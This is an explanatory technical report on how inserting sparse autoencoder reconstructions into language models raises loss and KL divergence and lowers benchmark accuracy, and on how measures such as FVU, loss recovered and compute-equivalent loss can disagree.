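# How reconstruction error from inserted sparse autoencoders changes a language model's behaviour

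## What does inserting a sparse autoencoder do to a language model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few learned parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs on language models in the hope that each part will correspond to something a person can recognise and name. The sum never matches the original state exactly. Inspecting the parts does not affect the language model, but many experiments replace the original state with the sum and let the model continue running, which changes its predictions. The results then partly reflect the altered model rather than the one the researcher set out to study.

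### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The models in this report are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, has 26 layers, and each activation contains 2,304 numbers.

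A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the result at each position separately. Each part adds its output to a running total instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. At each position, it is the sum of the token's embedding, which is the vector that first represents the token in the model, and the outputs of all earlier layers. All the layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing itself.

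Researchers train SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Replacing the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction is the most drastic of the three replacements, because later layers receive the earlier layers' results only through the stream.

### Encoder, decoder and the price of sparsity

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to analyse the model neuron by neuron. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) start from one proposed explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. The directions overlap, so this works only if few features are active at once. If this explanation is right, it should be possible to find a large set of directions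 such that every activation is a combination of just a few of them. One direction they found this way was active mostly on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s".

An SAE looks for such directions in two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of values f, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

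f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. Each entry of f belongs to one unit of the SAE, and each unit has its own direction, a column of D. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, calls these units latents to distinguish them from the concepts that the language model may or may not be using. f is much longer than the activation. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a similar release for the Qwen models, the SAEs for activations of 4,096 numbers have about 65,000 latents, sixteen times as many, of which 50 or 100 are active at each token.

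With that many latents, a network free to use all of them could copy the activation perfectly and explain nothing. The training loss therefore has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, S, penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets its weight. Three variants are common:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the latent values (an L1 penalty).
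- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it alone; the penalty counts the active latents.

Researchers developed the later variants to reduce the reconstruction error. An L1 penalty depends on the size of the latent values as well as their number, so it shrinks all of them, including the ones that were right. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with the ReLU. When a feature is absent, the encoder's value for it is low but not always negative, and the ReLU lets the small positive values through. Lowering the offset b removes these false positives but makes the encoder underestimate the feature whenever it is present. A separate threshold can remove them without causing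 this underestimation. Even with a threshold, for a given training method and number of latents, a sparser code typically means a worse reconstruction.

Two numbers describe where an SAE sits on this trade-off. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with that of a trivial guess, the average activation x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

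An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE with an FVU of 1 does no better than guessing the average every time.

### The error term

Whatever the reconstruction misses is the error term, e = x − x̂. It follows at once that

x = x̂ + e

This identity follows from the definition of e, so it holds for any SAE. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use it to treat both the latents and the error as parts of the language model's computation.

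A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of three numbers, x = (4, 2, 1), and suppose that two latents are active: one with value 4 and direction (1, 0, 0), the other with value 2 and direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). With the offset c at zero, the decoder gives

x̂ = 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (4, 1.2, 1.6)

e = (4, 2, 1) − (4, 1.2, 1.6) = (0, 0.8, −0.6)

The squared length of e is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If the average activation is (1, 1, 1), its squared distance from x is 9 + 1 + 0 = 10, so the FVU for this activation is 1/10, or 0.1. In practice, the FVU is calculated over many activations, as the average squared length of e divided by the average squared distance between x and the average activation.

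The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) varies a good deal between models and layers. Marks and colleagues report that errors account for 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M, a very small research model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured an FVU of 0.06 at the first layer of Gemma 2 2B and 0.53 at layer 22, using residual-stream SAEs with an L0 of about 100. Their figures come from prompts for specific tasks, such as two-digit addition and multiple-choice science questions.

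FVU is an average weighted by variance, so it can also be low when an SAE reconstructs one dominant direction well and everything else poorly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, a model in which a few enormous values put nearly all of the variance along a single direction. The SAEs reproduced that direction almost perfectly and explained 99.96% of the total variance, but they left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

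### Three ways of using an SAE

The least intrusive way to use an SAE is to read the model's activations with it. The language model runs as usual, the researcher records its activations, and the encoder turns them into latents. Nothing the SAE produces goes back into the model, so the model's behaviour cannot change. The latents may still describe the activation incompletely, because they don't capture the reconstruction error e.

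To splice in a sparse autoencoder, the researcher pauses the model partway through its forward pass (the run from input to prediction), replaces x with x̂ and lets the remaining layers continue. In the toy case, those layers receive (4, 1.2, 1.6) instead of (4, 2, 1). Splicing in is the only one of the three uses that can distort the model's behaviour before the researcher has edited anything.

The remaining option is to splice in the reconstruction and add the error term back. The later layers then receive x̂ + e, which equals x, so the model's output is unchanged, but the latents can now be edited. Li and Subramani do this when they ablate a latent (set it to zero to find out what depends on it). They compute e on the unedited input, hold it fixed and change only the latent. If the second latent in the toy case is set to zero, the decoder gives (4, 0, 0), and with the error added the later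 layers receive (4, 0.8, −0.6). This differs from the original activation only by that latent's contribution.

Without the error term e, the same edit would send (4, 0, 0) onward, and a comparison with the untouched model would mix the effect of editing the latent with the effect of losing e. One remedy is to compare the spliced model before and after the edit. Delisle and Tan do this when they define a latent's importance as the further rise in loss from setting it to zero in a model that already runs on the reconstruction. This isolates the latent's effect, but measures it inside the altered model.

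In practice, these uses can differ by a single setting. The *Usage Guide* for SAELens, an open-source library for working with SAEs, covers all three. Encoding recorded activations leaves the model unchanged. Attaching an SAE to the model puts the reconstruction into the forward pass. The "use_error_term" setting, which the user has to turn on, restores the original activation. One of the guide's worked examples zeroes the ten most active latents at every token position and writes the decoded result back into the model with no error term.

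### Measuring a change in predictions

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures error in the reconstructed activations. To measure how inserting the autoencoder changes the model's output, researchers compare the model's predictions before and after insertion, usually by cross-entropy loss or KL divergence.

Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Suppose the text so far is "The keys on the table", the only possible continuations are "are" and "is", and the next word is "are". The original model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.2. With the SAE spliced in, it gives "are" 0.6 and "is" 0.4. The loss on this token rises from −ln 0.8 = 0.22 to −ln 0.6 = 0.51, an increase of 0.29. Lieberum and colleagues use the average of this increase over a large sample of text as their main measure of how faithful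 an SAE is, and Delisle and Tan call it the splice cost.

KL divergence leaves the true next token out of account and compares the two distributions directly. With p for the original model's probabilities and q for the altered model's, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens:

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.23 − 0.14 = 0.09

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

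Cross-entropy loss and KL divergence do not always rise together. Had the next word been "is", the loss would have fallen from 1.61 to 0.92, although the model's prediction had shifted by just as much. If "are" is right in about 71% of the contexts where the model makes this pair of predictions, the rises and falls cancel and the average loss does not change, even though the KL divergence is 0.09 in every one of those contexts. Cross-entropy measures how well the altered model predicts text. KL divergence is more relevant for drawing conclusions about the original model, because it measures how closely the altered model's predictions match the original's. Several other measures build on the loss, and they can give very different impressions of the same SAE.

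### Distance in activation space and behaviour

The standard training loss for an SAE includes neither cross-entropy nor KL divergence. Training on squared distance gives the SAE no information about how its reconstruction affects the language model, and it penalizes errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction. People who use the SAE care about what the model does next, which can depend more on the error's direction than on its length.

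In the toy case, suppose one later layer responds only to the first number of the activation, and another responds to 0.8 × (second number) − 0.6 × (third number). The first layer gets 4 from both the original and the reconstruction, so splicing in the SAE makes no difference to it. The second gets 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 from the original but 0.96 − 0.96 = 0 from the reconstruction, so an SAE with an FVU of 0.1 has removed everything that layer was responding to.

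Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of the Gemma 2 models had roughly the same fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), but those on the residual stream consistently increased the loss more. They conjecture that a single attention or MLP output is usually a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in it is a small error in the total, whereas an error in the stream itself affects the rest of the network. An FVU measured at one place in a model is therefore a poor guide to the damage at another.

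Minimising reconstruction error is not a sufficient goal. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) gives the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by assigning a latent to each possible point, but it would reveal no structure. The paper also notes that, at realistic sizes, an SAE with some remaining error may miss the features that matter most for behaviour. It therefore also tests its SAEs by inserting them into the model and measuring the loss and the KL divergence. For a few of its SAEs, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) adds the KL divergence to the training objective after ordinary training, so that the latents will matter to the model's predictions as well as to the reconstruction.

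## How much performance is lost, and which measure shows it fairly?

Inserting an SAE into a language model usually makes the model's next-token predictions worse. Researchers measure the damage in four main ways: the rise in loss, the KL divergence from the original model, the share of the loss increase from deleting the activation that the SAE avoids, and the pretraining compute that would give a model the same loss. The same SAE can look nearly perfect on one measure and poor on another.

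### Rise in loss

The simplest measure is the difference between two average cross-entropy losses on the same text:

rise in loss = L(spliced) − L(original)

McDougall and colleagues use it as a primary measure for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. They average over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, leaving out the tokens that mark padding and the start and end of a text. Some papers instead give perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 25 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. If the loss rises from 2 to 3, the perplexity rises from 7.4 to 20.1.

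### Why loss and KL divergence can disagree

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a" and the next word is "cup". The original model gives "cup" a probability of 0.5, "mug" 0.4 and "bucket" 0.1. With the SAE spliced in, it gives "cup" 0.5, "mug" 0.1 and "bucket" 0.4. The loss on this token is 0.69 in both cases, so the rise in loss is zero. The KL divergence covers the whole distribution:

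0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.55 − 0.14 = 0.42

Two formulas show when the averages over a lot of text agree. Write p for the original model's probabilities, q for the spliced model's, and t for the frequencies with which each token really follows in that context. Then, summing over all tokens:

average rise in loss = Σ t × ln(p/q)

KL divergence = Σ p × ln(p/q)

The change in average loss is certain to match the KL divergence only if t equals p, meaning the text follows the original model's own distribution. This is true of text sampled from the model, but generally not of text written by people. In the earlier example, splicing lowers the probability of "are" from 0.8 to 0.6. If "are" is right 80% of the time, the average loss rises by 0.09, the same as the KL divergence. If "are" is right only 60% of the time, the original model was overconfident, and the average loss falls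 by 0.10.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a fall of this kind. With 56 or more active latents, the model had a lower loss when it ran on the reconstruction than when it ran on its own activations. The method used the true next token to choose which layer to reconstruct, but this does not fully explain the fall, because the loss was still 0.206 below the original when the choice depended only on the model's own top prediction. A fall of that size cannot happen unless the predictions have changed, so it is evidence that the reconstruction altered the model, even if it made the model better at predicting text.

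### Loss recovered depends on the baseline

A rise in loss of 0.2 is hard to judge on its own. Many papers therefore compare it with the damage from removing the activation altogether:

loss recovered = (L(ablated) − L(spliced)) ÷ (L(ablated) − L(original))

A score of 1 means splicing in the SAE leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the ablation. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, uses zero ablation as the baseline. So does *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which also reports the rise in loss itself. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses mean ablation, which replaces every activation with the average activation.

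Take an original loss of 2, a spliced loss of 3 and a zero-ablation loss of 13:

(13 − 3) ÷ (13 − 2) = 10/11 = 91%

The model's perplexity has nearly tripled, but the score is still 91% because the zero-ablation baseline is so bad. Its loss of 13 is worse than the 12.5 a model would get by giving equal probability to each of 256,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues object that zero-ablating the residual stream does so much harm that an SAE can explain the model's behaviour very badly and still get a high score.

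If mean ablation gives a loss of 8 in the same model, the loss recovered by the same SAE is 5/6, or 83%. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from 2026, uses another scale, which equals 1 when the loss is unchanged and 0 when it has doubled. On that scale the SAE scores 50%. All three numbers are correct, but readers cannot compare them without knowing the underlying losses. If a paper publishes the original, spliced and ablated losses, readers can calculate the other measures themselves.

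The same difficulty affects KL divergence once researchers normalise it. Karvonen and colleagues define a KL score that is also 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than zero ablation:

KL score = (KL(ablated) − KL(spliced)) ÷ KL(ablated)

They used the KL score, which measures KL divergence relative to ablation, to compare SAEs trained on layer 10 of Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy of the model whose weights were still random. Loss recovered is meaningless for the random copy because it cannot predict text. The trained model's SAEs had the higher KL score, even though splicing them in caused a larger KL divergence. Ablation did far more damage to the trained model, so the larger error was still a smaller share of the total.

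### Pretraining compute with the same loss

Gao and colleagues propose comparing the spliced model with weaker language models instead of with a broken one. Researchers know roughly how loss falls as pretraining compute increases. They can therefore estimate how much compute it would take to pretrain a model with the same loss as the spliced model, and divide that by the compute used to pretrain the original.

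If loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent α, the calculation is

share of compute = (L(original) ÷ L(spliced))^(1/α)

With an illustrative α of 0.05, the loss of 3 in the worked example corresponds to (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%, of the original compute, although the loss recovered was 91%.

This conversion also shows that the same rise in loss is worse for a stronger model. Under the same curve, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is like dividing the compute by about 315, while a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 is like dividing it by about 8. Strong models have already learned the easy regularities of text, so each further reduction in loss takes more compute, and the same rise undoes the gain from more compute.

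Compute-equivalent loss depends heavily on the fitted scaling curve. With an α of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the spliced model in the worked example matches a model trained with 1.7% of the original compute, over fifty times the figure for 0.05. A curve that levels off at some minimum loss would give a different figure. Fitting a curve properly requires models of different sizes, trained in the same way and tested on the same text, which outside researchers often lack. Compute-equivalent loss is therefore best for showing the rough scale of the damage. It is less suitable for ranking two similar SAEs, for which the plain rise in loss is enough.

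The measure also matches two models only on average loss. A small model and a damaged large one may make quite different errors, and an SAE can hurt performance much more on some tasks than on others.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

Early SAEs greatly reduced performance even in small models. When Cunningham and colleagues inserted an SAE into layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, equivalent to a rise in loss of about 0.47, from 3.22 to 3.69.

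An early set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small did somewhat better. The model's original loss was about 3.3, and inserting any one of the SAEs kept it below 3.6. The increase was small in early layers and larger in later ones. The developer first described these results as pretty good. Critics objected that Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, which has nearly seven times as many parameters, also differ by roughly 0.3 on the text they were trained on. The comparison is loose, since GPT-2 small was tested on different text with a different tokenizer, and there is no smaller GPT-2 to compare it with. But the developer agreed that the drop in performance was probably about that large, and revised the claim to say that the scores were good compared with previous ones.

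The best-known figure comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Measured against zero ablation, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. A reader who saw only the 98.2% could easily conclude that the SAE captured nearly everything GPT-4 was doing at that layer.

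Critics who applied the compute measure to a wider range of SAEs guessed that most SAEs of the time left a model with 1–10% of its effective compute, or less. Few papers gave enough information to calculate the figure.

### SAE suites and benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer SAEs do better on loss, mainly because of better training methods and larger dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Among the Gemma 2 2B SAEs with 65,000 latents, loss recovered differed clearly by type at an L0 below 100. It was highest for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens and so can use more latents on some tokens than on others, and lowest for ReLU SAEs. Most types were about equal at an L0 between 100 and 500.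 Larger dictionaries also generally improved loss recovered.

For Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, two papers from 2026 give scores close to the ceiling:

- *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a loss recovered of 0.991–0.993 and a KL score of 0.984–0.985 for SAEs with 65,536 latents at layer 18.
- *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a loss recovered of 0.989 for an SAE with about 65,000 latents, an L0 of 87 and 500 million tokens of training data. With 5 million tokens and an L0 of 86, the score was 0.984.

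In *Size Doesn't Matter*, the shortfall from a perfect score is about twice as large on KL as on loss. Some of the change in the model's predictions evidently does not appear in the average loss, as expected from the argument about t and p.

The scores in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also show that small differences near the top of the scale can reflect large differences in damage. Using a hundred times more training data raised the score by half a percentage point, which reduced the unrecovered part from 1.6% to 1.1%, or by nearly a third. On the round numbers used above (an original loss of 2, a zero-ablation loss of 13 and an exponent of 0.05), the two scores correspond to about 19% and 31% of the original training compute. Qwen3-8B's actual losses may be quite different, but these estimates suggest that a score of 0.99 is compatible with a substantial loss of capability.

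Performance also depends on where the SAE is inserted, but studies disagree about which location is worst. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raise the loss most in Gemma 3, as they do in Gemma 2. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at an L0 of 80 and 160, on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. Performance suffered most when they replaced the attention outputs. McDougall and colleagues take the attention output before the layer's final linear map, whereas He and colleagues take it after. It is unknown whether this explains the disagreement, so neither result should be assumed to hold for a new model.

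Depth also mattered in Qwen3-1.7B. On the residual stream and MLP outputs, He and colleagues' SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually improved towards the end of the network. They suggest, without having tested it, that the early layers hold simple local features, which are easy to reconstruct, and that the next few mix features more heavily. A single average for a whole SAE suite or a figure from one middle layer would hide this pattern.

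### Explained variance and model size

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus the explained variance, takes less compute to calculate than any of the four measures because it does not require running the rest of the language model. Within one model, it can be a reasonable guide. When Gao and colleagues kept the number of active latents fixed and varied only the total number, reconstruction error had a smooth power-law relationship with both the rise in loss and the KL divergence. This relationship did not always hold when they changed the number of active latents after training.

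*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* argues that explained variance is misleading across models of different sizes. Its author trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 32 times as many latents as there are numbers in the activation, and spliced them back in. With eight active latents, the results for the middle layers were:

| | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | Pythia-410M, layer 12 |
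|---|---|---|
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Total variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Explained variance | 80.7% | 96.1% |
| Spliced loss ÷ original loss | 1.660 | 1.765 |

The SAE for the larger model explains much more of the variance, but only because the total variance is 18 times greater. Its error is nearly four times as large in absolute terms. The loss rises by 77% in the larger model and by 66% in the smaller one. At all six sparsity levels, from 8 to 256 active latents, the larger model has both higher explained variance and a larger proportional rise in loss.

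The finding about explained variance is convincing, because it follows from the arithmetic and agrees with later work on massive activations. In layer 12 of Pythia-410M almost all the variance lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan give a formula for how much error this can hide. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost exactly, then

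FVU outside the dominant direction ≈ total FVU ÷ (1 − w)

In GPT-2 they found a w of 0.97, which makes the error outside the dominant direction about 33 times the reported figure. The size of this effect varies widely across the published suites. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the two error figures are within about 5% of each other. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is typically 2.1 times the total, and for Qwen-Scope it is 98.8 times. The Qwen-Scope figure comes almost entirely from a few extremely large activations, which the Qwen team removed before training. When Delisle and Tan filtered out such activations, the ratio fell to about 1.03. How a paper handles less than 1% of the activations can therefore determine the explained variance it reports.

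The claim that larger models lose more has weaker support. The author notes that dividing by each model's own loss can distort a comparison between models. By the figures in the table, if Pythia-70M's original loss is more than 16% higher than Pythia-410M's, its absolute rise in loss is also larger. The measurements are also noisy, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.53–1.83 and 1.62–1.95 for the two loss ratios. Every SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens, which probably hurt the larger SAEs more.

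A follow-up in the same log supports the last of these objections. With 32 active latents and 100 million tokens of training, the loss ratio fell from 1.27 to 1.10 for Pythia-70M and from 1.29 to 1.08 for Pythia-410M, so the larger model now lost less. With eight active latents, where the original gap was widest, the author retrained only the SAE for Pythia-70M. Five times as much training halved the model's proportional rise in loss, from 66% to 33%, but raised explained variance only from 80.7% to 86.3%. Larger models may still be harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of active latents, larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents in total to reach the same error. Larger SAEs may overcome this, and the finding does not show that behaviour must get worse with scale.

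Explained variance can also be a poor guide to an SAE's effect on behaviour within a single model. He et al. found that doubling L0 from 80 to 160 made little difference to explained variance but generally improved the loss. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs for Pythia-1.4B that explained less variance than ordinary ones at every sparsity level but kept the loss closer to the original when each SAE received the unaltered model's activations. Anyone choosing between SAEs for an experiment that splices them in should measure the loss or KL divergence directly.

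### Does an SAE need a low loss to be useful?

One reply to these figures is that an SAE can be useful without replacing part of the model. Someone who wants to detect lies, monitor for a dangerous topic or explain how a model handles one narrow task does not need the spliced model to predict all text well. On this view, comparing the spliced model with a smaller language model matters only if the aim is a complete account of the original model.

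In SAEBench, the SAEs that preserve the loss best are often not the best on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested groups of latents from general to specific, had middling scores for loss recovered but did best on several tests of whether separate concepts have separate latents. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity is necessary but not sufficient. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, an ordinary SAE and two variants that score latents by cosine similarity were almost identical in loss recovered and KL score. But when a single latent was used to identify a property of a text, such as its language, accuracy was 67% for the ordinary SAE and 81% for the variants.

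Critics answer that good results on a narrow task are too easy to get. In the extreme case of a single token in a fixed context, there is only one activation to explain, so a researcher could call that whole activation a feature, reconstruct it perfectly and learn nothing about how the model works. A wider task makes it harder to do this, but critics still worry that the latents describe the chosen examples rather than the variables the model computes with. An explanation built on such latents may fail on new inputs, including the unusual ones that matter most for safety. These critics therefore require, at a minimum, a low loss across all kinds of text.

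Defenders point out that some explanations of narrow tasks hold up on examples designed to break them. The two sides also disagree about how language models work internally. If a model runs on a small number of general algorithms, an SAE that works only on selected tasks has probably missed them. If the model relies more on a huge collection of separate rules of thumb, an SAE could describe some of them correctly and leave out many others. No one has settled which description better fits large models.

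How much the rise in loss matters depends on how researchers use the SAE. Developers of a monitor that only reads latents can test its accuracy directly on new examples, so the rise in loss adds little. Researchers who splice in the reconstruction and then draw conclusions about the model's mechanisms have no such independent check. For them, a large rise in loss or KL divergence means that the experiment leaves out part of what the original model was doing. A small rise is only weak evidence that little was left out, especially in a strong model. Most tokens are easy to predict, and a fraction of a large model's components may be enough to get them right, so an SAE could remove a lot of internal structure and leave the average prediction almost unchanged.

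## Which inputs and tasks are damaged most?

The rise in loss is an average over tokens, so very different patterns of damage can produce the same figure. A rise of 0.05 could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that the loss stayed the same on 98% of tokens and rose by 2.5 on the other 2%, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 12. If that 2% contains the answers to arithmetic problems, or the first word of a refusal, the model has lost an ability even though the average loss has barely changed. Researchers have to test the spliced model on specific kinds of text and specific tasks to find such damage.

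### Text longer than the training context

The first systematic test of this kind, in 2024, used early SAEs for GPT-2 small. The model can read 1,024 tokens at once, but the developer had trained the SAEs on passages of only 128 tokens. The testers ran 100,000 tokens through the model in passages of 1,024 and measured the SAEs' performance at each position. The text came from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages also used for training, so the test passages differed from the training passages mainly in length.

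The SAEs performed normally up to position 128. Beyond it, the reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the rise in loss all increased steeply. SAEs in the early layers, from about 1 to 4, did much worse than those in later layers, some of which still worked fairly well up to about 200 tokens.

Part of the explanation is probably how GPT-2 represents position. It adds a separate learned vector to the token embedding at each position, and an SAE trained on 128 positions is never trained on the vectors for the other 896. The testers thought this accounted for most of the error at the start of the network, where the activation is the token's embedding plus the position vector. They doubted it fully explained the error in later layers, where activations are about ten times larger and the position vector is a small part of them. The encoder may also be worse at separating features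 from noise when the activations are unfamiliar. The test did not distinguish between these explanations.

Developers now train SAEs on longer passages, but the same problem could recur at greater lengths. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE for GPT-4o with a training context of 1,024 tokens, far below the model's maximum context length. Loss measured on short passages is weak evidence of how such an SAE would perform on a whole book or a long chat.

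### Loss and accuracy can disagree

GPT-2 small correctly answered 26.6% of 1,000 questions from LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a short passage. Inserting an SAE lowered accuracy slightly at an early layer and considerably at a late one.

Loss on ordinary web text did not reliably predict this pattern. On web text, the damage grew with every layer up to layer 10, then fell slightly at layer 11. On LAMBADA, loss was about the same at layers 10 and 11, but accuracy was lower at layer 11. Loss was also a poor predictor of errors on individual questions. The rise in loss and the reconstruction error each had roughly the same distribution whether or not splicing changed the model's answer from right to wrong.

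Splicing can affect accuracy and loss differently, partly because the answer is a single token, while the loss also covers the rest of the passage. Accuracy also depends only on which word the model ranks first. Suppose the correct word has a probability of 0.40 and its closest rival 0.35. If splicing changes these to 0.36 and 0.39, the answer becomes wrong, although the loss on that token rises by only 0.11. If the correct word instead falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the loss rises by 0.41 but the answer is still right. The testers also found questions that the model got right only after splicing, although the correct word had become less likely, because the words it had preferred lost even more probability.

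The Children's Book Test gives the model twenty sentences of a story and asks for a missing word in the next one. On this test, the pattern across layers was the reverse of the one on LAMBADA. GPT-2 small got 41.9% of 1,000 questions right without an SAE. With an SAE in an early layer its accuracy was about zero, and with one in a later layer it kept about two thirds of its original accuracy. A layer chosen for its LAMBADA score would therefore have been one of the worst for these long stories. The likely reason for the reversal is that the passages are long compared with the SAEs' training context.

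### Benchmark scores for larger models

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three Gemma 2 models with and without an SAE spliced in. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The scores are percentages, and those for TruthfulQA are from its single-answer multiple-choice version:

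| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 → 44.2 | 55.0 → 50.9 | 24.1 → 23.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 → 64.2 | 61.2 → 58.3 | 30.5 → 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1 → 70.9 | 65.3 → 61.0 | 33.8 → 30.2 |

The drops on MMLU and HellaSwag are much larger than their standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points. The drops on TruthfulQA are less certain because their standard errors are about 1.6 points.

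Guessing would score 25% on MMLU and HellaSwag because both offer four options. The 2B model lost 21% of its advantage over guessing on MMLU and 14% on HellaSwag, while the 27B model lost 3% on MMLU and 11% on HellaSwag. The most damaged task therefore differed between models. With one SAE per model, it is impossible to tell whether model size or the particular SAE caused this difference.

Delisle and Tan's SAEs raised the average loss by 0.089 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.080 in Gemma 2 9B, or about 3% of the original loss in each case. The comparison with the knowledge-test results is rough because the SAEs are different, but it suggests that a rise of this size can accompany a drop of several points on such a test.

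Much larger drops are possible. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) used captioned pictures to train SAEs on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that answers questions about images. The loss recovered on held-out captions was comparable to published figures for text-only models. On three benchmarks of questions about images, accuracy fell slightly when they replaced activations with SAE reconstructions only at the image tokens. When they replaced activations at every token, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers.

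Rajaram and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difference between captions with simple instructions, on which they trained the SAEs, and complex multiple-choice questions. That is plausible, but the SAEs' extreme sparsity, an average of five active latents per token, may also have contributed. The good result for image tokens is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an SAE in a later layer could reconstruct those tokens badly and still do well on this test. In another of their experiments, setting the activations at all image tokens to zero after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions, apparently because the model had already copied the relevant information from the image to the text tokens.

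Few papers report scores for step-by-step reasoning with an SAE spliced in, partly because researchers who study reasoning tend to avoid the damage. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) describes SAEs for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on reasoning traces in mathematics, science and code. Its interventions keep the error term to avoid degrading the models' performance, so they don't show how well the latents alone would support a long chain of reasoning. A small error could matter more in such a chain than in a multiple-choice test, because each step depends on the ones before it.

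### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

Developers usually test an SAE on the kind of text they trained it on. For instance, He and colleagues trained SAEs for Qwen3 chat models on educational web pages and tested them on held-out pages from the same collection. Their figures therefore do not measure how much the SAEs would damage the models' responses in a chat.

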